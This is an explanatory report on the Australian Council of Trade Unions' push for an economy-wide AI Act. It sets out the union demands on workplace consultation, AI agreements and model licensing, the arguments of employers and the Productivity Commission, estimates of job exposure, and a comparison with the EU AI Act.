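# The Australian Council of Trade Unions' call for an Australian AI Act

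## The ACTU's proposal and the law it would change

The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), founded in 1927, is the national peak body for Australian unions. Most of the country's unions belong to it, and their members work in hospitals, schools, banks, mines, shops and government offices. The ACTU represents these workers in national wage hearings, parliamentary inquiries and talks with ministers. Its Congress, a meeting of union delegates held every three years, sets its policy. Many of its member unions are also affiliated with the Labor Party, which has governed Australia since 2022 under Prime Minister Anthony Albanese.

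Since 2024 the ACTU has pressed the Australian government for binding national rules on artificial intelligence (AI), including an Australian AI Act, a single law for the whole economy with a regulator to enforce it. No such act exists, and the ACTU does not appear to have published a draft. Its British counterpart, the Trades Union Congress, has written a "ready-to-go" bill on AI at work, according to Computer Weekly's *TUC publishes legislative proposal to protect workers from AI*. The ACTU has set out parts of its proposal in a Congress policy, submissions and evidence to inquiries, media releases and an opinion article, and the proposal has changed over time.

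### AI under existing Australian law

Australia has no general AI statute. When a bank screens job applicants with software, or a hospital uses a program to read scans, the same laws apply as for any other tool. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists consumer, privacy, anti-discrimination, competition, data protection and copyright law among them. Work health and safety law and employment law also apply. The paper concedes that Australia has few "upstream" rules for AI, which apply while a company is still building or installing it, although such rules exist for gene technology and nuclear technology. The 2024–25 federal budget set aside $4.2 million to clarify and strengthen existing laws. The priorities were reviews of health care, consumer and copyright law, and did not include workplace law.

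Besides the statutes, Australia has guidance that companies are not legally required to follow, chiefly a set of AI Ethics Principles and, since September 2024, a Voluntary AI Safety Standard.

The unions are most concerned about a gap in the Fair Work Act, Australia's main national workplace relations law. Enterprise agreements, the collective contracts that set pay and conditions at a particular employer, must include a term on consultation about major workplace change. Awards, which set minimum conditions for an industry or occupation, include a similar term. Under the usual wording, the duty to consult begins only once the employer has made a "definite decision" to introduce a major change that is likely to have a significant effect on employees. The employer must then tell affected staff what will change, discuss the effects and ways to reduce them, and genuinely consider the staff's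 response, but it does not have to change its decision.

Suppose a warehouse operator buys software that scores how fast its staff pick orders. The operator can usually compare vendors and choose a product before it has to consult anyone. If the effect on staff is not "significant", it may never have to consult anyone at all.

*Proposals to use artificial intelligence as a pretext to expand union control* (2025), a briefing note against the union agenda by the Minerals Council of Australia, the mining industry's lobby group, traces the wording to the Termination, Change and Redundancy Case of 1984. In that case, the ACTU asked for a duty to consult before the employer decides. By the Minerals Council's account, the Conciliation and Arbitration Commission, a predecessor of today's Fair Work Commission, rejected the idea as impractical and settled on the rule that still stood in December 2025.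 So, as both sides know, one of the ACTU's central demands on AI is a forty-year-old demand about technology in general.

### The three options of September 2024

The government had already expressed doubts about relying on general laws and goodwill. In January 2024 it reported a broad consensus that voluntary commitments from companies would not prevent harm. In September the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its proposals paper, which described the current regulatory system as "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI and asked for comment on ten mandatory guardrails.

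The guardrails were binding duties for high-risk AI, meaning uses likely enough to harm people that special rules should apply. They would cover both developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them. An employer with a CV-scanning tool, for example, is a deployer. An organisation would have to publish an accountability process and run a risk management process. It would have to protect its systems, control the quality and origin of its data, test its models and keep monitoring them in use, and make sure a human can intervene. The organisation would also have to tell people when AI makes a decision about them or generates what they are looking at, and give them a way to challenge the result. Finally, it would have to share information with other firms in the supply chain, keep records that outsiders can check, and undergo a conformity assessment, a formal check of compliance with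 the guardrails.

None of the ten guardrails on the mandatory list required an employer to talk to its staff before introducing a system. The closest thing was the voluntary standard's tenth guardrail, which is engagement with stakeholders. The tenth guardrail on the mandatory list was conformity assessment instead.

Officials then offered three ways to give the guardrails legal force:

- **Domain-specific approach:** Parliament would amend existing laws, field by field, to include the guardrails.
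- **Framework approach:** Parliament would define the guardrails once in a framework law, and amend existing laws so that they take effect through those.
- **Whole-of-economy approach:** Parliament would pass a new AI act that applies across all sectors.

The ACTU's call for an AI act corresponds to the whole-of-economy approach. But the ten duties on the September 2024 list were the same under all three approaches, so the choice was about what kind of law would impose them and who would enforce it. Much of what the unions want concerns what the duties require, and a new act based only on that list would not have included it.

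### What the ACTU has asked for

The ACTU's earliest full statement is *Artificial Intelligence*, the policy its Congress adopted in June 2024. It has 78 paragraphs, many of them declarations of principle, and never uses the phrase "AI act". But delegates called for a National Artificial Intelligence Authority and for enforcement through "legally binding mechanisms, not through voluntary codes". They also rejected the choice between regulating by risk and regulating by rights, and said that rights should come first, with risk assessment in support. The government's paper three months later was organised around risk.

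The policy is more specific about the workplace. A new "Introduction of Change" regime would require employers to consult on the potential use of AI before making a final decision. Decisions that affect workers would have to be open to internal and external review, whether or not AI was involved, and workers would have a right to know how and why a decision was made, and who made it. Unions would gain the right to bargain collectively over AI. Employers would remain responsible for unfair dismissals and discriminatory decisions even when software produced them, and technology suppliers could share the liability. Contractors would get the same protections as employees.

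The most contentious item is a right for workers to refuse AI completely, in the public interest, in fields where it "would be inappropriate or carry undue risk". The policy's only example is medical decision-making. The Minerals Council of Australia calls the right a veto for workers and unions. Sally McManus, who led the ACTU as its Secretary until 2026, said in the ACTU's *Unions welcome PM's AI intervention* that unions did not want to veto the use of technology, "only to veto the harm it could cause". Her position is softer than the Congress text, which would allow outright refusal, but only in some fields.

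The claim that workplace AI is inherently high risk came a little later, in the ACTU's October 2024 submission on the guardrails. The Minerals Council lists it among the positions in the ACTU's policy, but its own footnote cites the submission. In the passage the Council quotes, the ACTU described AI systems "in any manner affecting the work that workers do", including how work is allocated, as high risk by nature. The government's paper had named software that optimises parcel delivery as an example of low-risk AI that should flourish unimpeded. Such software also decides which driver goes where, so under the ACTU's wording it would seem to be subject to all ten guardrails.

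ACTU officials have at other times described the category more narrowly. Brandon How's *Union backs EU-style AI authority for Australia* reports that Assistant Secretary Joseph Mitchell told a House of Representatives inquiry into digital workplaces about high-risk uses in recruitment, promotion, termination and task allocation, along with surveillance. A statute could list those uses, whereas the phrase "in any manner" would cover nearly all workplace software.

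By late November 2024 the ACTU was explicitly calling for an AI Act. A Senate committee had just recommended one, and on 26 November the ACTU said in *Unions welcome plans to protect workers from AI misuse* that an over-arching act would be "vital" to a coordinated approach across government. In December, it said in *One in three workers at risk from AI* (2024) that it would argue for action "on a whole-of-economy basis" in its talks with the industry department.

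The next large addition came on 29 July 2025, just before a government roundtable on economic reform. The ACTU's *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI* (2025) proposed that every employer reach an AI Implementation Agreement with its workforce before introducing new AI technology. The agreement would contain guarantees on job security, skills and retraining, transparency about how the employer uses AI, and privacy and data collection. A National AI Authority and a national AI act would support these agreements. Mitchell added that companies without an agreement should be ineligible for government contracts and for funding such as research and development incentives. According to the industry department, the research and development tax incentive supported AI, machine learning and computer vision projects worth $478 million in 2022–23.

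It is unclear how strong these agreements would be, because the ACTU's release refers in one place to compelling employers to *consult* and in another to requiring them to *reach agreements*. iTnews used the first reading in its headline, *Union calls for 'mandatory' employee consultations on AI programs* (2025). An employer that only has to consult can go ahead over its staff's objections, but one that needs an agreement cannot, unless somebody has the power to impose terms. The ACTU did not name an arbitrator for deadlocks, or say whether a café with six staff would need an agreement to use a chatbot.

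In September 2026 Melissa Donnelly, the newly appointed ACTU Secretary, extended the proposal from the workplace to AI models themselves by calling for a licensing regime. *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control* (Donnelly, 2026) proposes regular safety audits and continuing transparency duties for AI products sold in Australia. Developers would need effective governance and guardrails against high-risk uses, and would have to report major incidents. Breaches would bring "stiff penalties", and a model that caused harm by operating unsafely could lose access to the Australian market.

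Donnelly wanted to give the job to the government's AI Safety Institute, with greater powers. The institute would need those powers to issue licences and ban products, because its role under the government's national AI plan is to monitor and test AI capabilities and share what it learns with ministers and regulators, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. Donnelly did not specify which models would need a licence, or how the scheme would treat models that their makers let anyone download for free, to which a ban on sales would not apply.

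Donnelly added a condition about timing in evidence to the parliamentary Joint Select Committee on AI in November 2026. *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* (Sugue, 2026) reported that the ACTU wanted the regulatory framework in place before major American developers are allowed to train models in Australia. The ACTU repeated the point on 10 November in *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*, its response to the government's promise of rules for frontier AI companies. It called such protections a "precondition" of training frontier models, the most capable of their time, in the country. This condition would apply to a company when it wants Australian data centres, which is earlier than a licence to sell would apply, when the company enters the Australian market.

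### Which laws would have to change

The table below sorts the ACTU's demands by subject and, where the ACTU has named a law, by that law. The ACTU itself has not sorted them by statute.

| Demand | Date | Where it would sit |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties for high-risk AI, with workplace AI in that class | October 2024 | AI act |
| National AI Authority | June 2024 | AI act |
| Model licensing, audits, incident reports, penalties, market bans | September 2026 | AI act, or a separate law for the AI Safety Institute |
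| Permanent labels on AI-generated content | June 2024 | AI act |
| Consultation before the final decision | June 2024 | Fair Work Act, awards and enterprise agreements |
| Right to bargain over AI; clear power for the Fair Work Commission to settle disputes about it | June 2024 | Fair Work Act |
| AI Implementation Agreements | July 2025 | Probably the Fair Work Act, with support from an AI act |
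| Explanation and review of decisions about workers | June 2024 | Both |
| Right to reject AI in some fields | June 2024 | Workplace law, or the rules of the profession |
| No public money without an agreement | July 2025 | Procurement and funding rules |
| Protection from AI-driven stress and work intensification | June 2024 | Work health and safety laws |
| Privacy protection for employee records | June 2024 | Privacy law |
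| Consent and payment for training data | June 2024 | Copyright law |

An AI act on its own would therefore deliver less than half of this list. Several of the demands that affect workers most directly don't need an AI act. The Minerals Council of Australia, which opposes the demands, estimated that "relatively minor amendments" to the consultation rules in the Fair Work Act could achieve the union agenda. The ACTU has also pursued some protections by other routes. In October 2026, it supported a review of safety law that would add protections from AI and workplace surveillance (*Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks*, 2026).

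The two bodies of law overlap most on the review of automated decisions. The September 2024 guardrails already included a way for people to challenge what an AI system does to them, and an AI act could give that right to rejected job applicants as well as rejected borrowers. But a worker who loses a job because of a software score wants the job back or compensation, and the Fair Work Act provides those remedies through the Fair Work Commission and the courts. The Congress policy also calls for changes to workplace law, so that no employer can "hide behind the veil of 'the machine did it'".

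The regulator is the least settled part of the design. Under the 2024 policy, a national authority would mainly coordinate efforts across government. By July 2025 the ACTU wanted a regulator with the resources to support workers through technological change, and in September 2026 it wanted a licensing body inside the AI Safety Institute. In November Donnelly asked the parliamentary committee for a regulator with enforcement powers to oversee AI in workplaces and uphold labour protections. Testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities and ruling on whether a bank consulted its tellers need very different staff. The ACTU has not explained whether one body would do both, or how it would divide the work with the Fair Work Commission.

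## The arguments for and against a single AI law

### The unions' case

The ACTU makes four main claims for its proposal, and they do not all support the same part of it.

One argument for a single AI law is that voluntary rules do not bind the employers and developers who cause harm. Some Australian evidence supports this. Natalie Sheard, who researched businesses that use AI to hire, found that they did not know about the government's voluntary AI Ethics Framework, had not carried out comprehensive risk assessments and did not properly tell applicants that they were using AI. *Additional challenges* (Parliament of Australia), a chapter of a 2025 report by a House of Representatives committee on digital workplaces, cites Sheard's work but does not give the number of businesses she studied.

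The ACTU also argues that separate laws leave gaps and lead agencies to take inconsistent approaches. Other groups also favoured a single act when the government consulted on its guardrails in 2024. Swan (2024) reported in *Time-Consuming and Costly* that the Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance, the union for journalists and performers, called an economy-wide act the only option that would deliver safe AI. The Australian Academy of Science preferred an act because it thought one law could adapt better to a fast-moving technology. It conceded that an act would take the longest to implement, and called this a "substantial risk" because the guardrails were urgent.

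The productivity argument is that workers take up AI more readily when they feel secure in their jobs. In a July 2026 ACTU media release, Sally McManus said Australians distrust AI because workers see no clear benefit from it. On this view, job guarantees also help employers, because staff who expect a new system to replace them have little reason to make it work.

Finally, the ACTU says that AI companies cannot be left to regulate themselves. According to the ACTU's *Unions welcome new AI Safety Institute*, developers and users of AI have already taken workers' content and breached their rights. Thomas Burt, a voice actor, told the House committee, for example, that a client had cancelled his contract under false pretences, then fed the recordings they had made together into an AI model that could imitate his voice.

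Only the claim about gaps and scattered agencies is an argument for a single act, because Parliament could address the other claims by amending existing laws or passing a short statute for the AI Safety Institute. The unions therefore have to show that one act would work better than a set of amended laws.

### The case against an act

The most careful argument against a single AI law came from the Productivity Commission, the government's independent research and advisory body on economic and social policy. Its *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) proposed that governments first ask whether existing laws and regulators already deal with a risk and, if they don't, whether clarifying or amending those laws would close the gap. Governments should consider new regulation only if it wouldn't, and then only if the benefits exceed the costs.

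The Commission wanted governments to compare AI with what would happen without it. It is fair to compare a self-driving car with a competent human driver, since human drivers also cause road deaths. A diagnostic tool that makes mistakes may still reduce harm in a remote town with no specialist.

Applying this framework, the Commission ruled out a new AI act. Courts would have to decide what the act's terms meant, and a ruling in a competition case might make little sense in health care or company law. The act would also overlap with existing statutes. Even if Parliament drafted it tightly, businesses would often face more uncertainty than under rules that courts had already tested. If regulators neglect AI because they lack money or expertise, governments can fund them properly without passing an act.

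This is a good argument against duplicating consumer or privacy law. It is less persuasive about work, because the submission does not discuss employment law. Its list of existing protections includes consumer and contract law but omits the Fair Work Act, where the unions say the biggest gap is.

The Commission kept to its approach in a 2025 report on data and digital technology, which recommended applying existing laws to AI. Bran Black, chief executive of the Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, praised the report in the council's *Productivity Commission provides the right middle ground on AI regulation*. Black accused the ACTU of "trying to cut off Australia from global technology change". That is unfair to the ACTU's stated position. In evidence to a Senate inquiry, summarised in *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers* (Parliament of Australia),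 the ACTU spoke well of AI that helps doctors read scans and of robot waiters that give people with disabilities a way to work.

Technology companies objected mainly to the cost and the idea of one regulator. The Tech Council of Australia, whose members include Microsoft, Google and Atlassian, told the 2024 consultation that a new regulator would be "time-consuming and costly" and would concentrate expertise in one place when every agency needs it. In an earlier consultation, it called a single act "counter productive" and proposed a body of experts to advise existing regulators, according to InnovationAus' *Tech Council balks at EU-style AI Act*. Even so, it accepted that some new guardrails were necessary. The four big banks also opposed a standalone act, Swan reported.

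Ai Group, a national employers' association, asked for a combination of the other two options, which were to amend laws field by field and to pass a framework law. Its *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024) is mostly about small and medium-sized firms, which might have to hire compliance staff or consultants and would struggle to monitor a product long after selling it. Ai Group asked for subsidies, templates and a phased start. It also wanted workplace relations to be treated separately, describing the area as already "exceptionally prescriptive and complicated".

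Opposition to an act also came from outside business. The Law Council of Australia (2024), which represents the legal profession, preferred guardrails to a comprehensive act at such an early stage.

Not all of industry opposed binding rules. In September 2024, the Australian Information Industry Association's *AIIA Welcomes Australian Government's AI Mandatory Guardrails Proposal and Voluntary Standard* (2024) urged the government to adopt the guardrails quickly, if possible before the next election. The association had helped shape the guardrails as a member of the expert group that advised on them. A month later, its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) supported clear, risk-based rules but asked for enough flexibility to let the industry grow. Accepting binding duties falls well short of supporting the ACTU's act, but it undercuts any claim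 that business as a whole found such duties unworkable.

The Minerals Council of Australia objected on different grounds in December 2025. It argued that unions were using AI as a "pretext" for powers they had sought for four decades, and that those powers would amount to a veto over technology. It said little about the form of an AI law.

One argument against the Act is that it would give unions leverage over every AI purchase. The ACTU treats any AI that affects work as high risk, so the present threshold of a "significant effect" on staff would disappear, and employers would have to consult about even the *potential* use of a system. A union that disliked the plan could claim that the consultation was inadequate and take the employer to the Fair Work Commission, which could decide whether the plan went ahead. The union might lose, but it could still use the threat of delay to bargain with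 the employer.

Delay is a real drawback, and the Council is right to ask what the tribunal could order. But a duty to consult does not mean that businesses would need union "permission", as the Council concludes they would. Employees can already ask the Fair Work Commission to rule on whether an employer consulted them properly, and the ACTU's change would make that dispute happen earlier. The Council's objection is stronger against AI Implementation Agreements, if the ACTU means that employers must reach one rather than just consult.

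The Council also relies on the Termination, Change and Redundancy Case of 1984, but that is a weak reason to refuse earlier consultation now. The tribunal was setting a standard for industrial awards, and Parliament can change the version of that standard in the Fair Work Act at any time.

A New South Wales bill of November 2025 was a more recent example of what the Council feared. It would let union officials inspect "digital work systems" when they suspect a breach of safety law, such as software that sets excessive workloads. The bill's definition includes any algorithm, automation or online platform, so the Council warned that it could cover almost any programmed machine or IT system on a mine site. Unions can gain these powers without an AI act, which is one reason the Council put so much effort into workplace and safety law.

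### Whether existing law covers AI at work

The House committee's answer on this point was the clearest, and it favoured the unions. The committee found that it is unsettled whether introducing AI or automated decision-making counts as a "major change" that triggers the duty to consult under the Fair Work Act. The employer decides first, and staff who disagree can take the dispute to the Fair Work Commission. But they can only do so if they know about the system, and Alysia Blackham, an associate professor, told the committee that many workers learn of it only after it has monitored them or led to them losing their job.

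Employers that do consult staff may be unable to explain the change. The Finance Sector Union described an insurer that used AI to alter its rosters. The insurer's managers did not understand how the system produced its results, so they could not tell staff what data the new rosters were based on or why they were necessary. Solving that problem would require a legal duty on developers to build systems that their customers can explain, and changing when consultation must begin would not be enough. The committee found it unclear whether the Fair Work Act could make developers liable for harm.

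The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, another national employers' body, saw no gap in the law. It told the committee that "it is not the place of the employment commission to interfere" in how an employer runs a business. This argument is about who should decide, and it would apply whether or not the law were clear.

The committee also agreed with the unions on most of the remedies. In *The Future of Work* (Parliament of Australia, 2025), it recommended that the government class AI used for hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal as high risk, and adopt the mandatory guardrails. It also wanted employers to consult before, during and after introducing new technology, and to disclose their use of AI. Workers would gain a right to an explanation, and no system could make a final decision without human oversight. The Minerals Council of Australia points out that a Labor majority made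 these recommendations, so they are not a neutral verdict. However, the legal uncertainty over "major change" is real, and the Council does not dispute it in its briefing.

The Productivity Commission first asks whether existing law deals with a risk, and existing law does not clearly deal with this gap. The Commission then asks whether existing law could be changed to do so, and Parliament could amend the Fair Work Act. This weakens the argument that workers need a single act. It is also awkward for employers' groups that recommend repairing existing laws, because the Minerals Council opposes this change as one of the largest extensions of union power ever made.

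### Whether early consultation slows adoption

The dispute is over whether the law should require consultation, and how early it should happen. Few of those involved deny that consultation can help. The Business Council itself told the House committee that failing to consult will "naturally" damage a company's performance and reputation.

The evidence that consultation helps is plentiful but mostly weak. The ACTU told the Senate inquiry that among workplaces with AI, those with union representatives, works councils or safety committees were less likely to report heavy loads, painful positions, loud noise or long hours. This is a correlation, and a warehouse with an active safety committee may well have had fewer painful lifting jobs before it bought any AI. The Victorian Trades Hall Council, the state's union body, contrasted Swedish mines, which involved workers in automation and became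 safer, with British manufacturers that rushed, dismissed many staff and had to rehire them months later. But the two industries differ in so many ways that consultation may explain only a little of the difference in outcomes.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations cited better material in the government's response to the House committee. In case studies from across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, people often credited worker consultation as an important factor in successful AI projects. Such studies can show how consultation helps, for instance when nurses or tellers spot a flaw that the buyer missed, but they can't show how the same project would have gone without it.

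Many employers apparently do not consult workers unprompted, even if doing so would benefit them. Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney studied nursing, retail and the public service, and Nicholas Davis, one of their directors, told the Senate inquiry that workers were "invisible bystanders" to the introduction of AI. Public sector unions pointed to Robodebt, the automated scheme that miscalculated welfare recipients' debts. Managers thought the change too minor to consult on and repeatedly dismissed staff concerns.

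There is even less evidence about the costs. The House committee accepted that consultation costs businesses a significant amount, but the Minerals Council's briefing doesn't estimate the length of the delay it predicts. Much would depend on the threshold for requiring consultation. Six weeks of talks would be a small part of a hospital's long process of buying a diagnostic system, but it would be unreasonable to require them every time a supplier adds an AI feature to payroll software. The ACTU's broad definition of high-risk AI doesn't clearly rule that out.

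### How many jobs are at risk

In December 2024 the ACTU announced that one in three Australian workers was at risk of losing a job to AI by 2030. The number came from *AI and the Great Retrenchment*, a modelling report by the Social Policy Group. According to Stockhead's *AI report warns 30 per cent of Australian workers could be affected*, up to 33% of the workforce could experience "disruption to their jobs" if businesses adopted AI at a high rate and the government did nothing. In a milder scenario, the share was one in five.

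The ACTU thus presented the report's worst case as its finding and described disruption as job loss. The report did warn of large-scale redundancies. It argued that earlier machines spread slowly because firms had to buy, ship and install them, whereas AI arrives through software that firms already use. It added that Australia would struggle to create replacement jobs because it relies on raw material exports and has few complex industries.

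Innes Willox, the chief executive of Ai Group, chaired the group that produced this forecast. He called it a "bleak" worst case and said that past technical revolutions had created more jobs than they destroyed. In Ai Group's own 2024 survey, by contrast, 62% of businesses expected AI to have no net effect on headcount, 23% expected a decrease and 15% an increase.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Wired Belt*, a study of how AI could affect Australian politics, collects figures from the research body CEDA, the consultancy McKinsey and the education company Pearson. SBS's *Afraid of AI replacing you?* reports figures from the investment bank Barrenjoey and from *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025), a study by Jobs and Skills Australia, the government's workforce agency.

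| Estimate by | Share of workforce | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| CEDA, 2015 | About 40% | High probability of computerisation within 10 to 15 years |
| McKinsey, 2024 | About 9% | May need to change occupation by 2030 |
| Social Policy Group, 2024 | Up to 33% | Disruption by 2030, worst case |
| Pearson, 2025 | 26% | High risk of automation |
| Jobs and Skills Australia, 2025 | 4% | At risk of automation by generative AI |
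| Jobs and Skills Australia, 2025 | About 30% | High exposure to augmentation, in which AI assists the worker |
| Barrenjoey | 10.9% | High risk of replacement |
| Barrenjoey | 22.3% | Medium risk of replacement |

Adding Barrenjoey's high and medium groups together gives "one in three". Jobs and Skills Australia has a figure of nearly the same size, but it counts people whom AI is likely to help. These are also estimates of exposure, meaning what AI could do to a job, and CEDA's estimate shows how far exposure can exceed what has happened so far. It looked 10 to 15 years ahead, to a period that began in 2025, and unemployment in February 2026 was 4.2%.

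That last figure comes from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), which is based on observed employment. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and February 2026, employment grew by 5.6% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. The department also compared employment in 355 occupations with each occupation's earlier trend. Where exposure was one standard deviation above average, employment was about 2% lower than the trend implied.

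Even this small effect loses statistical significance under two other measures of exposure, or when the researchers exclude the COVID-19 period from the earlier trend. Many of the most exposed jobs, such as filing clerks and keyboard operators, were declining long before ChatGPT. But the effect was clearer in recent quarters than at the start, as one would expect if firms take time to adopt AI before cutting staff. The department did not study pay, work intensity or surveillance, which are a large part of the unions' complaint.

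Its data also stop before the largest recent case. On 20 October 2026, National Australia Bank, one of the country's four biggest banks, announced that about 2,500 workers would leave over the financial year, according to The Queenslander's *NAB axes thousands of jobs in major restructure* (2026). Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (2026) reported that most would leave before Christmas. The bank's results had fallen well below analysts' expectations, so the cuts alone are poor evidence of how many jobs AI is replacing.

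The New Daily's *How NAB workers found out about layoffs* (2026) reported that NAB staff learned of the decision by email, at the same time as shareholders, with "meetings to follow". The ten guardrails of September 2024 would not have required the bank to talk to them sooner. An AI Implementation Agreement with job guarantees might have, but only for jobs cut because of AI, and the two sides would probably have disagreed about which jobs those were.

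## How the proposal compares with the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the closest existing law to the single, economy-wide statute that the ACTU wants. However, the ACTU asks for considerably more on work than the act provides, and the EU has postponed most of the act's workplace rules until December 2027.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote in September 2024, when the government was consulting on its guardrails, that duties on developers and deployers would bring Australia closer to the EU. The ACTU cited Europe in its 2024 policy to argue that rules should protect contractors as well as employees, but did not name a European law. Brandon How's headline on the ACTU's evidence to the House committee described the regulator it wanted as "EU-style".

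### How the EU act works

The act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans a few uses, such as scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. It allows a longer list of high-risk uses but attaches detailed duties to them. Companies must also disclose that a chatbot is a machine and mark AI-generated media. The act places almost no rules on most other software, such as spam filters.

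Most of the high-risk duties fall on providers, the EU's term for developers. Before selling a system, a provider has to manage its risks, check its data, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and assess whether it complies with the act. Among the listed uses, outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric systems, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the act in July 2026. A company that sells hiring software therefore assesses its own product.

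The EU Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers must document these models and publish a summary of the training content. The summary requirement is close to the ACTU's demand for public disclosure of copyrighted training data. A company that knows it is developing one of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and assess and reduce the model's "systemic" risks, meaning harms on a very large scale.

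### The EU's rules for employers

The list of high-risk uses, given in full in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, has two entries on employment. One covers AI for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The other covers AI intended for any of these purposes:

- making decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship, promotion or termination
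- allocating tasks on the basis of individual behaviour, personal traits or characteristics
- monitoring and evaluating people's performance and behaviour.

A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives four grounds for exemption: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or does preparatory work. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, and must document that decision and register the system. A listed system that profiles people, for example by analysing their reliability or performance at work, is always high-risk.

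In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) for these rules. The guidelines are not binding, but their examples show which tools officials would treat as high-risk. Under the draft, software that compiles attendance records into monthly reports is exempt, and a desk-booking tool is not on the list. An algorithm that sets ride-hailing drivers' pay is high-risk, so the ACTU is right that European rules cover more than employees. A manager's signature doesn't change the classification; Angene (2026) told employers in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a human's decision.

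The act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. For example, a call centre may not use software to score how cheerful its agents sound. A year after the act's bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action to enforce them.

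The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of employers that use high-risk systems, which are fewer than those of providers. Employers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Before using the system at work, they must inform the affected workers and their representatives. They must also tell individuals when the system makes, or helps make, decisions about them.

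The EU AI Act doesn't require employers to consult workers about an AI system or get their consent before using it. The EU leaves that to other laws. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92* confirms that existing duties to inform and consult workers still apply, including those in a 2002 directive. Article 2(11), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets member states keep or pass laws that protect workers better, and allows collective agreements that do the same.

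German law adds a good deal to what the EU act requires. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer with a works council (an elected body of employees) needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors staff. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. This is much closer to the ACTU's AI Implementation Agreements than anything in the EU act. If Australia copied only the EU act, its workers would get the notice without the consultation rights that accompany it in Europe.

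### What applies in December 2026

The timetable below includes the changes that the EU made in July 2026 as part of a package to simplify its digital rules.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including emotion recognition at work; a duty to promote staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those models; disclosure rules for chatbots |
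| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, including employment (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

For now, the EU act does not require a European employer that scores its staff with AI to tell them, or to have anyone oversee the system. The duty to promote AI knowledge does apply, but the July changes weakened it. Employers must now "take measures to support" their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

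The delay may also be permanent for many products. The European Union exempted high-risk systems that are on the market before the new start date, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, so a retailer could buy an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 without taking on any of the high-risk duties. Public authorities must make their older systems comply by August 2030. Because suppliers update workplace software often, disputes will probably arise over which changes are "significant".

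The EU blamed the postponement on late technical standards and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The delay lends some support to the Australian Academy of Science's warning that a single act would take longest to implement, since the employment duties will start 40 months after the EU act came into force. But the delay is a weaker argument against the ACTU's workplace demands, because a duty to consult staff does not depend on technical standards for data quality or accuracy.

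### Where the ACTU asks for more, and where it is vaguer

The ACTU's definition of high-risk AI is much broader than the EU's. Its October 2024 wording covered AI that affects work "in any manner", whereas the EU lists particular uses. For example, a food delivery app might suggest busy areas to couriers, who can ignore the suggestions without penalty. The European Commission does not class such an app as high-risk, but the ACTU's wording would seem to include it. The EU's list makes it easier for a company to know whether it has duties, but a company can also design a product to avoid the listed uses.

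Like the EU AI Act, the ACTU's proposal would put duties on developers and deployers. It goes further on liability: the ACTU wants suppliers to share responsibility when their software leads to an unfair or discriminatory outcome. The EU act allows penalties for providers that break its rules, but doesn't require them to compensate affected workers.

The ACTU's proposal and the EU act differ most on how much say workers have over AI. The ACTU wants employers to consult workers while still considering AI and to reach an agreement before introducing it. It also wants a right to reject AI completely in some fields. The EU act contains none of these. The ACTU's policy would also keep AI-based decisions out of injured workers' compensation claims, while the EU act allows AI to assess eligibility for essential public benefits but classes it as high-risk. The EU act is more definite on emotion recognition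 than the ACTU, which asserts a right to work "free of surveillance" in one paragraph and seeks only "reasonable limits" on surveillance in another.

The EU doesn't require a licence to sell an AI model. The provider of an advanced model must notify the Commission and manage the risks, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. Under the ACTU's licensing regime, a model would have to meet safety conditions before it could be sold. The EU is clearer about which models are covered. Its act presumes that a model belongs in the most advanced group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while the ACTU has not proposed a threshold. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* also counts a company as a provider whether it supplies its product "for payment or free of charge", but the ACTU has not said how it would treat free models.

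The EU has a single AI Act but divides its enforcement. National authorities supervise employers and most AI systems, and the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has also had exclusive responsibility for most systems whose developer built the underlying model as well. It can inspect these developers' premises and order access to the systems. The ACTU has instead proposed giving the job to one authority, though its choice of authority has changed over time.

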